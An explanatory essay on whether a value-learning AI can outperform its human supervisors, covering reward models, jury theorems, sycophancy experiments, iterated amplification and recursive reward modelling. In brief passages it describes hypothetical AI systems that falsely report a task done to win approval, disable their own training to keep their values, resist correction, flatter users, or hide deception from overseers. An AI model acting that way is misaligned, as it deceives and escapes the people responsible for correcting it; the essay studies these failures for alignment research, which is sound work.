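# Can a Value-Learning AI Improve Beyond the Humans Who Taught It?

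## What it would mean to learn values beyond one's teachers

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour, judgements or words, and then act on that inference, so that nobody has to write the goal out in full. The system's supervisor is whatever supplies the training signal, which is usually a person but sometimes a person with AI help or a model trained on human judgements. The learner starts out dependent on its supervisor but may not have to stay that way. Perhaps it could take part in its own teaching and come to judge what people want more accurately than the people it learned from.

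The idea grew out of dissatisfaction with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts so as to collect as much reward as it can. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that such an agent's goal is the reward itself, which is not the human goal that the reward stands for. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, begins without a settled goal. It considers many candidate utility functions (rules for scoring outcomes), weights each by how well the evidence supports it, and picks the action with the best weighted score. Leaving aside uncertainty about what an action will lead to, the rule is:

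score of an action = Σ over U of P(U | evidence) × U(outcome)

What Dewey's agent learns to value depends almost entirely on P(U | evidence), the probability that U is the right utility function given what the agent has observed. The agent can learn any utility function, but only if its designers first specify what counts as evidence about utility functions.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explained why writing the goal by hand looks unpromising. A very capable machine told to rid a patient of cancerous cells without harming the patient could steal resources or kidnap test subjects without violating the instruction. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then building a machine that maximises what the recogniser picks up. He later admitted the proposal was flawed. The easiest way for such a machine to get a high score is to mass-produce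 animatronic dolls. Banning the dolls doesn't fix much, because the machine would then search for the next easiest route to the same score.

Nobody can write down rules for recognizing a cat in a video, but engineers can train a system to do it, and Soares hoped that values, which are also hard to write down, could be learned in a similar way. But a system can learn the wrong thing from its training data. In an old machine-learning parable, a classifier trained to find tanks hidden in woodland learns to detect cloudy weather instead, because all the tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day. Someone labelling happy and unhappy lives for a value learner might similarly forget to include dolls marked as worthless, and the system could then value dolls as if they were people. Soares also pointed out that a system could understand what its operators meant and still not pursue it, just as people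 know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

### Reward models and the training cycle

In current practice the closest thing to a learned value is a reward model, a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a behaviour. The basic cycle, reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins with people comparing pairs of answers and choosing the one they like better. Developers fit the reward model to those choices. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

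P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Developers then train the main system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for answering too differently from how it did before this training.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward model as a way of making human judgement reusable. People judge thousands of cases, and the model applies the same standard to any number of new ones. Its score is still a proxy for the true goal, and if training optimises the score hard enough, it keeps rising while the true goal suffers. This is known as overoptimisation.

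### Three meanings of "beyond"

A learner can go beyond its teachers simply by performing better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small chess models only on records of human games. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at around 1500, as did one trained on games by players rated up to 1300. Such results are now common, and they involve no insight into anyone's values, because what counts as winning at chess was never in doubt.

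A learner could also go beyond its teachers by judging what people want more accurately than they do. Suppose a patient prefers the more reassuring of two summaries of a medical report, but would prefer the other after reading the report. A learner that picks the other summary has judged the patient's wishes more accurately than the patient did when rating the summaries. This assumes that there is a fact about what the patient wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), on the mathematics of group judgement, makes the same assumption explicit. The theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, and it is more controversial whether values and preferences can be correct or incorrect than whether beliefs can. Human behaviour may also leave what people want partly undecided.

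Finally, a learner could go beyond its teachers in which actions it can safely take. A learner's safe action set contains the actions it has adequate grounds to believe will not cause irreversible harm. For example, an AI system might control a chemical plant under an engineer who approves only the valve settings she has seen work before. If the system has a better model of the plant than she does, it might have good grounds for using settings she could not have approved unaided. An untested setting that happens to be harmless is not in the set unless the system has such grounds. A better understanding of what people want does not automatically enlarge the set, because a system can be quite certain that people don't want an explosion and still have no idea whether a given valve setting will cause one.

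It is these last two achievements, better judgement of what people want and a larger safe action set, that are in doubt.

### The argument for a ceiling

Training that rewards a learner for matching human judgement also rewards it for matching human mistakes. When the judges are wrong, a learner that gives the right answer gets less reward.

In an example from Soares, an operator asks a system to take a friend in danger to a safe place. The system can do that, or it can abandon the friend, spend the resources this saves on making the operator's life nicer, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second outcome, but hardly anyone who knew what had happened would. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies, named in earlier research, that a learner might pick up in such a situation. A "direct translator"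 reports what the model has represented as true. A "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available. Their answers differ only when the judge is fooled, and in those cases the human simulator gets the reward.

Zhang and colleagues proved that pure imitation has a ceiling. A model that fits its data perfectly reproduces the average of its teachers' behaviour, and an average can't be better than the best of the things it averages. The proof covers a model that samples moves in the proportions it learned. The chess models got past the ceiling because the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output, until the models almost always played the single most likely move. This amounts to a vote among the players, which removes a blunder that one weak player makes but most of the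 others don't.

The arithmetic of voting is old. Condorcet worked out the basic theorem in 1785. Take five judges who each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and suppose that they err independently. The chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A learner that is trained on all five judges and adopts the majority answer is therefore right about 84% of the time, more often than any of its teachers, even though they are its only source of information. More judges would raise its accuracy further. The judges' errors are random, meaning that they differ from judge to judge and average out.

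Shared errors don't cancel out, because they point the same way. If all five judges hold the same mistaken belief, the majority repeats it, and so does the learner. Real panels presumably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. Suppose one question in five misleads every judge, and on the rest each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently. Each judge still scores 70% overall, so checking the judges one by one wouldn't distinguish this panel from one with fully independent errors.

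| How the judges err (each is right 70% of the time) | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Limit with ever more judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| One question in five misleads everyone | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Always together | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The middle row is a simple case of a result by Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They considered jurors who see the same evidence and never influence one another. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and stops there. Voting removes the effect of individual jurors' mistakes in reading the evidence, but it can't correct misleading evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a jury of a thousand is as likely to be misled by it as a jury of twelve.

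People who rate an AI system's answers are in much the same position as that jury, since they all look at the same answer. But the system being trained writes the answers they judge, and training favours whichever answers they rate highly, including misleading ones. This makes their position worse than the jury's, because courtroom evidence isn't supposed to be selected for its power to mislead.

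A learner can sometimes gain a great deal from its teachers when their errors differ. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each had only 20% of them right. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Each wrong answer was picked at random from many, so the right answer was still the most common, even though only a fifth of the experts gave it. This would be impossible with yes-or-no questions, where the majority answer would nearly always be wrong if each expert were right only 20% of the time.

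The same researchers acknowledge that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions, and they describe two other ways a model can surpass its teachers. It can follow whichever teacher knows the subject, provided that people write more about what they understand than about what they don't. It can also combine facts that no single teacher knew together. For values, the first might mean taking its view of dying from hospice nurses and its view of debt from people who have been in it. That seems promising only where people with experience write more than people without it, and on moral questions people without experience don't seem to write noticeably less.

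Diversity matters in chess too. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games by players rated up to 1500 and found that it did not surpass those players, which they attributed to a lack of variety in the data.

### What a learner does with a shared mistake

A learner may not have to copy a mistake its teachers share. Harris and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. For a model that already has a good concept of honesty, "be honest" may be a simpler account of its feedback than "be honest, except where this rater slipped". Scattered slips would then be too complicated to be worth learning. This argument is weaker for shared mistakes that are themselves very simple, such as "agree with the user".

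Their experiment on this used a small language model, which had to judge whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were correct. When an answer was wrong, the model earned one point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with the user, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. If those values are spread evenly, flattery earns as much as honesty on average. The model approved 47.4% of the wrong answers before ordinary training on this flawed reward and 47.9% afterwards, so the training did not correct the problem.

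Other copies of the model also saw a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was on each problem. The researchers then tested these copies with a label that had never occurred in training, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. On average, the copies approved 21.6% of the wrong answers. The model learned to use the label in six of the nine training runs and stayed about as sycophantic as before in the other three. Shuffling the labels at random removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on their content.

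So a learner can do better than its feedback, at least in arithmetic. But this one did so because somebody had told it where the feedback was bad, and nobody can label a mistake that no one has noticed.

### The loop, and where new accuracy could come from

Most proposals for getting past the ceiling work in rounds. In each round, a supervisor trains a learner. The learner then joins or replaces the supervisor, and the improved supervisor trains the next learner. If each round adds a little accuracy, many rounds might add a lot, but errors may also build up.

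The forum post *Is recursive self-alignment possible?* suggests that a system might start from a modest "goal kernel" and refine it as it grows more capable, since a smarter system should be better at working out what humanity wants. One reply objected that this assumes the hard part, which is building a system that already aims at the right thing and keeps doing so as its abilities grow. Soares had described how that can fail. A learner that values the animatronic dolls can foresee that more training data would change its values, and its current values give it a reason to disable the training. This kind of self-refinement therefore needs a corrigible learner, one disposed to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it.

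A value learner also needs a new source of accuracy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that every self-improvement loop assumes some signal can substitute for human judgment, and that the quality of the substitute limits how far the loop can improve. A value learner has four plausible sources for such a signal.

One is plain thinking time. A rater with ten seconds makes mistakes that the same rater would catch in an hour, and a learner trained on the slow judgements can reproduce them quickly. This fits a goal that Soares thought especially hard to specify, doing what the operator would want with "more knowledge and time to think". But reflection with nothing to check itself against seems to run dry. Chen and colleagues report a study in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of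 change from round to round fell by 55%, and a single outside check at the third round got the process moving again. (The study measured how much the text changed, which is not the same as whether it got better.)

AI assistance can supply evidence that the supervisor lacked. An assistant able to check the friend's whereabouts would have exposed the false report of safety. Yang and colleagues note that human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors on tasks near or above expert level. The risk is that the assistant persuades people instead of informing them. Soares worried that very capable systems searching for moral arguments that people find convincing may turn up invalid ones. Asking people afterwards whether an argument was valid doesn't help if it has already convinced them.

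A language model also learns about human values before any supervisor teaches it. In pre-training, the initial phase, it learns to predict huge amounts of text, which contain far more testimony about what people want and regret than any rater could read. A few human labels might then mainly point the model to a concept it already has. But humans wrote that text too, and a misconception common enough to affect a whole panel of raters has probably influenced it.

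Contact with the world, such as seeing whether code runs or a bridge holds, is the one source that doesn't pass through human opinion. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top, then tests and other results of execution, then learned judges, and a model's confidence in itself at the bottom. They find that successful self-improvement roughly follows that order. A value learner can learn from experience that an action floods a valley, which bears directly on which actions are safe, but it can learn how much the people living there would mind only from what they say and do. Also, the harms that define the safe action set are the irreversible ones, which a learner can't safely discover by trial.

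## Iterated amplification, where the student assists its overseer

In December 2014 Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed that an AI system should help the person who supervises it. He described an AI agent, Arthur, that chooses the action it predicts a man named Hugh would rate highest. Arthur can't do much better than Hugh's ratings allow. To make Hugh a better judge, Christiano suggested letting him consult Arthur before giving a rating, an approach called approval-directed bootstrapping.

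Suppose Arthur drafts a contract and Hugh can't tell whether one of its clauses is risky. Hugh can ask Arthur what the clause would mean in a dispute. Arthur's explanation is another action, which Hugh could also rate with Arthur's help, and so on without end. Hugh doesn't have to follow this regress to the end, because he rates only a random sample of Arthur's actions and a reward model predicts his ratings for the rest. Early on, Arthur is a poor assistant and Hugh judges more or less alone. As Arthur improves, the two together become a better overseer for Arthur to learn from. Christiano thought this could continue until the available technology, rather than Hugh's ability, limited Arthur's intelligence.

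If he was right, the limit on what an AI can learn from human judgement would rise as the AI improved. The extra accuracy would come mainly from more thinking time, because the assistants do work that Hugh could have done himself with enough time.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

Christiano turned the idea into an explicit algorithm, ALBA, and had written code for parts of it by October 2016. Its successor is iterated amplification, which has two steps in each round. Amplification makes a supervisor more capable by giving it time, copies or AI assistants. Distillation trains one fast model to reproduce the output of that slower, more capable process. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, puts the loop in a single line, where H is the person and A is the model:

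A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

The model starts out random, so in the first round H ignores it and the model learns to imitate H. In Cotra's example, the model is learning to be a personal assistant. Once it can do the job about as well as H, H can assign one copy to the meeting schedule, another to the client's lunch and another to the client's budget, and then combine the results. The copies are no wiser than H, but they are fast and H can use many of them, so H and the copies together should make better decisions than H would alone. The next model trains on those decisions.

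AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, improved in much the same way. A neural network suggested moves, a slow search used the network to look further ahead, and the network then trained to predict what the search would choose. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and iterated amplification has no such outside check. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) explain that the goal is implicit in how the person splits up a question and combines the answers. They hoped the model would learn people's values from those choices while it learned to be competent.

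### One question through two levels

In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano gave a small example of how splitting a question helps. A system can't determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but it can give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre, which is 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. A person who asks it for those two figures can work out that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

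Harder questions need more levels. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei imagined comparing two designs for a public transit system, which part of their breakdown divides roughly like this:

- Which design is more useful?
  - Which groups of passengers would each design serve badly?
  - How many people would use each one, and could it carry them?
  - How often would each suffer delays or stop running?
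- Which design costs more?
  - What have comparable projects cost to build?
  - What would maintenance cost over the years?
  - How much disruption would construction cause?
- What could go wrong with each design?

Suppose the lower-level answers show that one design saves commuters ten minutes a day and the other reaches a poor district that has no service now. The person coordinating the work has to make a value judgement about which matters more before anyone can say which design is more useful. The model then trains on the combined answer, so it learns something about how that person weighs commuters' time against service to the poor district.

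In each round, the person makes only one split. When the person asks which design is more useful, the model answers directly, because it learned to handle questions of that size in an earlier round. The finished model also answers the top question directly, possibly by a method quite unlike the one in the outline. The splits don't have to be efficient. As long as seeing the answers to the smaller questions improves the final answer at all, the model has something better than its own output to learn from.

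### How the loop could outgrow the person

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates the gain by setting distillation aside and supposing that each round of amplification only doubles the time a person has to think. After t rounds, the answers are those the person would give with 2ᵗ days to work on each question. After 13 rounds that is 8,192 days, or about 22 years. A person with that long to spend on one question could presumably beat most experts who had a day.

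Without distillation, the resources needed would also double each round. Distillation is supposed to keep the answers fast, though each copy will probably be a little worse than the process it imitates. One reader asked Shah why a model that can learn from such slow answers couldn't learn the same things by watching an ordinary person for long enough. Shah replied that it might, but that alternating amplification and distillation should be much more efficient, because amplification supplies better examples.

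Shah's picture assumes that many people working briefly on separate pieces of a problem can match one person thinking about it for a long time. Researchers call this assumption factored cognition. If each person consults two copies of the previous model, and the first model is useless, then the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After twenty rounds, the group has more than a million people, but each has worked only briefly, and perhaps none of them understands the whole problem.

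Christiano calls the end point of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates Hugh answering questions with the help of the machine. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that training would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Christiano nevertheless considered HCH the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

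Christiano once guessed that a finite version of HCH could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity. In this version, each person has a day to think and can ask ten questions, and the tree is ten levels deep, which comes to about a billion days of work. He added that most people were less optimistic. The definition of HCH also has a problem. If people keep passing questions down unchanged, nobody ever answers them, and more than one pattern of answers can satisfy the definition. One possible pattern is an answer so persuasive that everyone who reads it repeats it. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out bad solutions like this one.

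### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the loop at OpenAI on five puzzles whose answers they knew but withheld from the model. A short hand-written program, instead of a person, played H and split each question.

| Task | Question | How H split it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles? | Ask about half as many shuffles, then the same again from there | 7,000 |
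| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Ask for the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching this pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
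| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

In the shuffling task, H found where an item would land after 12 shuffles by asking the model where it would be after six, then where an item starting from that place would be after six more. H could look up the effect of a single shuffle and always got the right answer, so H could handle two or three shuffles without help. Once the model had learned those, H could use it for four to seven, and the process continued up to 63. To avoid calling H every time, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how H split questions. The second model worked with copies of the main model to produce the answers that the main model trained on.

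The researchers compared iterated amplification with supervised learning, in which the model trains directly on correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly, though it used about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information. Surpassing it was not a realistic goal, because correct answers are about the best training signal there is. Amplification needed only the thousands of splits in the table, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for supervised learning.

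This experiment showed that a model can learn from its own assisted answers without the process failing. But H never made a mistake, every question split cleanly into subquestions, every answer was either right or wrong, and nothing in the experiment involved anyone's values. Christiano and colleagues said that the experiment did not show whether people can break down interesting real problems.

### What happened when people and language models tried it

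Decomposition has since worked on a much larger scale. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved a 20-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system treated each move as a separate task, asked a language model for it several times, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any alternative. An error rate of one in 100,000 would have produced about ten wrong moves.

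*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains mathematically why this works. When other agents can soundly check each small claim, errors can stay close to zero even in a very long chain of reasoning. The explanation doesn't cover debates between language models, whose messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong". Questions about how to weigh commuters against a poor district look more like those debates than like moving disks.

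Two recent experiments included human participants. In one, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split questions into subtasks. The model answered the subtasks it was confident about, people answered the others, and the model assembled a final answer. Accuracy was higher than when people worked unaided, by 10 percentage points on fact-finding questions, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very hard exam questions. It was no higher on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the model divided up the subject of a conversation and left out the question of whether the AI was being deceptive. They used only the questions on which the model was least confident, so each gain was measured on about 30 questions or fewer.

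Some of the same researchers ran a larger follow-up study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI system had behaved safely or honestly. People's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% when Google's Gemini prepared subtasks for them, while Gemini alone scored about 63.4%. But on the questions Gemini got wrong, its help lowered people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of tests, assistance also lowered their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans from 89.7% to 84.9%.

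In both experiments the AI did the splitting, which is the person's job in Christiano's scheme, and nobody trained a new model on the results. The experiments are still relevant because the scheme depends on an assisted person judging better than the assistant alone. A gain of one point might be enough, since amplification only has to help a little each time. The fall in corrections is more worrying, because a model trained on these assisted judgements would learn from a supervisor who shared more of its predecessor's mistakes, the ones another round ought to remove.

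The interface may be part of the problem. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the changes. An overseer who split up the task and answered some parts before seeing the AI's answers might catch more errors.

### Insight that may not come in pieces

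Some abilities may not divide into parts. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano discusses an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme. A bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and so can't split the task into steps for people who each see only a fragment. Hubinger raises the possibility that trees of people can't reproduce flashes of insight. If difficult work needs such flashes, iterated amplification won't produce an AI system that can do it.

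Christiano himself had described a harder case in *Capability amplification*. Copies of a person who has never seen calculus each work for one day and then stop, and together they must write a good textbook on general relativity. A day may not be enough for any copy to understand the subject, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group, but the individual sentences they write must still explain the theory correctly. Christiano said this sounded like a hard problem.

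Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, could see how a crowd of such workers might carry out an algorithm that none of them understood, much as a person could follow written rules for replying in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. But he argued further that the workers' good intentions then wouldn't guide the result, because they couldn't tell whether the larger system was using an idea for good or ill without knowing what the idea was.

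Christiano replied that a system made of well-meaning parts becomes dangerous only when something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that did no such optimising and to combine them without introducing any. He also expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. Both men saw this as a disagreement about technical facts, and Christiano proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks where their predictions differed. The results on deception slightly support Yudkowsky's view, since deception is a property of a whole conversation that the pieces failed to capture, but we can't infer much from them about what better ways of splitting the task could do.

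### Keeping the goal intact through distillation

Even a perfect group of helpers is no use if the model trained on the group's answers ends up with different aims. One of Cotra's conditions for the scheme to work is that distillation must produce a model that behaves as the overseer would have, without losing anything important that the overseer values. Amplification must also not introduce bad aims.

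Yudkowsky used the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes to explain why this is difficult. Checking that the program solves the cube is easy, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would have no hidden aims that the person lacked. But Yudkowsky thought that a perfect imitator would need to be extremely capable, so developers would already have to know how to make a very capable system safe.

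Christiano agreed that the scheme couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped the overseer could understand what it was rating, because an amplified overseer should be smarter than the model in training and could also have tools for inspecting that model's reasoning. He considered this a hard problem in its own right. Hubinger pointed out that the overseer is always at least as strong as the process the model learns to imitate, but that the model may end up stronger than that process. Even a weaker model might manage to hide its deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

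A forum post about Christiano's algorithm, *ALBA*, questions whether it makes sense to keep a system "aligned" while making it more capable. A reward might match human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few strange ones that people have thought of. That may be good enough for a weak agent, but a more powerful one could create circumstances nobody had considered, where the reward may no longer match what people want. The weak agent would then have been aligned partly because it was weak. This objection seems right to me about fixed rewards. It is weaker if each new overseer can revise the goal before the next agent acts, but that again requires an overseer who understands what the new agent might do.

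### Rare mistakes and harmful inputs

Dividing a problem creates more chances for error. If an answer depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%, and a deep tree involves far more than ten decisions. In the 2018 experiment, the assisted system was slightly less accurate on each new level of questions than the model had been on the level below, because it needed several correct answers at once.

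Christiano's remedy was reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an AI that usually behaves well into a group that misbehaves less often. Three copies might discuss what to do, each propose an action, and vote on the proposals. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving, two or more will misbehave about 0.03% of the time. When only one misbehaves, the other two have to recognise each other's proposals as better.

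Choosing an answer as a group is harder than voting on a sum, because there may be many good answers. Suppose that 99 possible answers are good and one is bad, and that copies with different good answers have no way to agree. The group can then do no better than pick at random, so its failure rate stays at 1%. The group also fails if the bad copy is much cleverer than the others, since it can argue for mistakes too subtle for them to notice. A copy that spends its day arguing also has less time to think about the problem.

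Voting doesn't remove shared errors, such as those caused by an input that misleads every copy. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines an argument clever enough to persuade him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies of him saw it, all ten would sabotage the work. He proposes security amplification, which splits inputs into pieces too simple to mislead anyone. He sketches a procedure called meta-execution, in which no single person would see a whole complicated message.

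To make "simple" precise, Christiano defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person inventing questions at random would come up with Q. A question that people ask all the time has low complexity, and a carefully constructed trick has high complexity. The defence works if the simplest question that can corrupt a person is more complex than the pieces into which the group can break everything down. Then the group can handle a dangerous question without any of its members meeting something dangerous.

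Christiano thought researchers could test part of this by searching for harmful questions. One person working full-time and writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a year, and a team that actively looked for attacks could do much better than random sampling. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no successful attack on a careful overseer. He felt unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions, and didn't know at what number between the two attacks would start to appear.

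But smaller pieces make the problem of insight worse. A group translates badly if no one in it sees a whole sentence, and after enough rounds it may be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss and proposed relying on an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still work out how to use expertise found elsewhere, but nobody knows whether they could. He later added that meta-execution couldn't provide security on its own.

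Pieces that look harmless on their own can also add up to something harmful. In one of Christiano's examples, the group asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Together, these questions can create a system that pursues its current description of the user's values and resists anyone who tries to correct it. Christiano thought that the human operators would need to understand this danger to avoid it, and that being sensible wouldn't be enough.

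### What extra thinking can't reveal about values

People can often supply value judgements on request, as in the transit example, and more time to think can improve those judgements. An overseer who learns which passengers a design would harm may change her mind about it, and the model can learn from her revised judgement. In that sense, iterated amplification could produce better judgements of what she wants than she made at the start.

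But the copies can only draw on what they know or can find out. In an appendix to *Capability amplification*, Christiano suggests that a day with someone may be too short to discover what they value, however clever the investigator. It might take a long period of reflection, or research on the brain. He illustrates the general difficulty with a person whose brain contains a random rule for answering yes or no to strings of digits, which arrive one per second. The only way to learn the rule's answer to a string is to present that string to the person. If this takes longer than the procedure lasts, no amount of work by assistants will reveal the answer.

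Some human preferences may be a little like that. A person may need to live in a town for years before she knows whether the new tram line was worth losing the old market, and a thousand copies of her, each thinking for a day, can't replace that experience.

Christiano didn't consider this a serious obstacle. He thought an AI system could work well with only a basic grasp of human values, as long as it remained under human control and kept up with its competitors. It could learn the rest later by spending more time with people. Until then, it would have to be especially cautious, because without a detailed understanding of what people consider terrible, it might do terrible things.

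## Recursive reward modelling, where agents help people judge

In iterated amplification, a person works out an answer with help from copies of the current model, and the next model learns to give the same answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a version in which the person only has to judge answers rather than produce them. An agent trains on a reward model fitted to those judgements. Since nobody shows the agent what to do, it can find approaches that no person would have suggested. In a 2016 Go match, for example, AlphaGo played Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

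Some work is too long or too technical for anyone to judge unaided. For such work, Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent, A₁, on a job simple enough for them to judge alone. A₁ then helps them judge a second agent on a harder job, and so on. Round k has four steps:

1. Agent Aₖ attempts the task.
2. The person judges the attempt with help from Aₖ₋₁.
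3. A reward model learns to predict the assisted judgements.
4. Aₖ trains to get high scores from the reward model.

Here the person splits up only the judging, and Aₖ can do the task itself in one piece. This weakens one objection to iterated amplification, that abilities such as translation may not divide into steps. Aₖ can translate by any method, provided that people can, with agents' help, tell a good translation from a bad one.

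### Judging a novel through reports on it

One example in the proposal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Training it would take a great many evaluations, and a person would need days to read each book.

Suppose each novel has 40 chapters. A₁ learns to summarise single chapters, and people can check each summary by reading the chapter. A₂ learns to report where a whole book's plot contradicts itself and how its characters change. To judge one of these reports, a person reads A₁'s summaries and looks up a few of the passages the report cites. A₃ writes the novels. To compare two of them, the person reads A₂'s reports, samples some pages and picks the better book, perhaps within an hour. The reward model for A₃ learns from many such comparisons.

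The person's taste still matters, for instance in deciding whether a bleak ending is a flaw. But over successive rounds, the person leaves more of the detailed judging to agents that have earned some trust.

Leike and colleagues warned that the helpers' reports must cover everything that matters. If no helper reports on whether the prose is dull, nothing in training stops it from becoming dull. They suggested having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. That might catch a forgotten item, but some qualities can't be judged from a report. For example, someone who reads in a summary that a chapter contains a joke still won't know whether it is funny.

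Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, wrote down where the helpers enter the process. In simplified notation:

feedback = G(what the agent has done; what the person prefers)

reward = M(current situation | all earlier feedback)

G is the process that turns behaviour and preferences into feedback, and M is the reward model. In the recursive version, the earlier agents become part of G. M receives only the feedback, so it cannot distinguish what the person prefers from what those agents left out. If the agent A₂ never mentions cruelty in its reports, the feedback will look as if the person reading them doesn't mind cruelty.

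### Is judging easier than doing?

The proposal depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Peer reviewers can often assess a research paper that they couldn't have written. Leike and colleagues also drew an analogy with computational complexity. Known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip.

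Helpers extend the analogy. Without them, the person can deal with problems of the form "there is a plan x that passes my check". With one helper, the problem becomes:

∃x ∀y: φ(x, y)

One agent proposes a plan x, the helper looks for an objection y, and φ is the person's check on whether the plan holds up against the objection. The person only has to recognise a flaw once the helper has pointed it out. More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for every", and finitely many are enough to express nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about.

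The analogy depends on the person's check being quick and always right. A person can check a list of cities that way, but not whether a transit plan treats a poor district fairly.

The assumption also fails outright for some tasks, and Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an example. Answering "yes" when someone asks whether a bridge is safe takes no effort, while checking the answer means analysing the bridge. They thought evaluation would again be easier than producing the answer if the agent also had to explain itself, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. That may be true, but an explanation can persuade someone of a wrong answer, and finding faults can be hard even for a capable judge. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and others in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly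 incorrect programs, even when they could write correct ones from scratch.

Delayed outcomes cause a different problem. If an agent introduces a new gene into an ecosystem, people may need decades to judge the outcome, and by then nobody may be able to undo it. People have to judge plans like this before anyone carries them out, which requires predicting their effects. So recursive reward modelling can enlarge the safe action set only as far as the helpers can correctly show people in advance what a plan would do.

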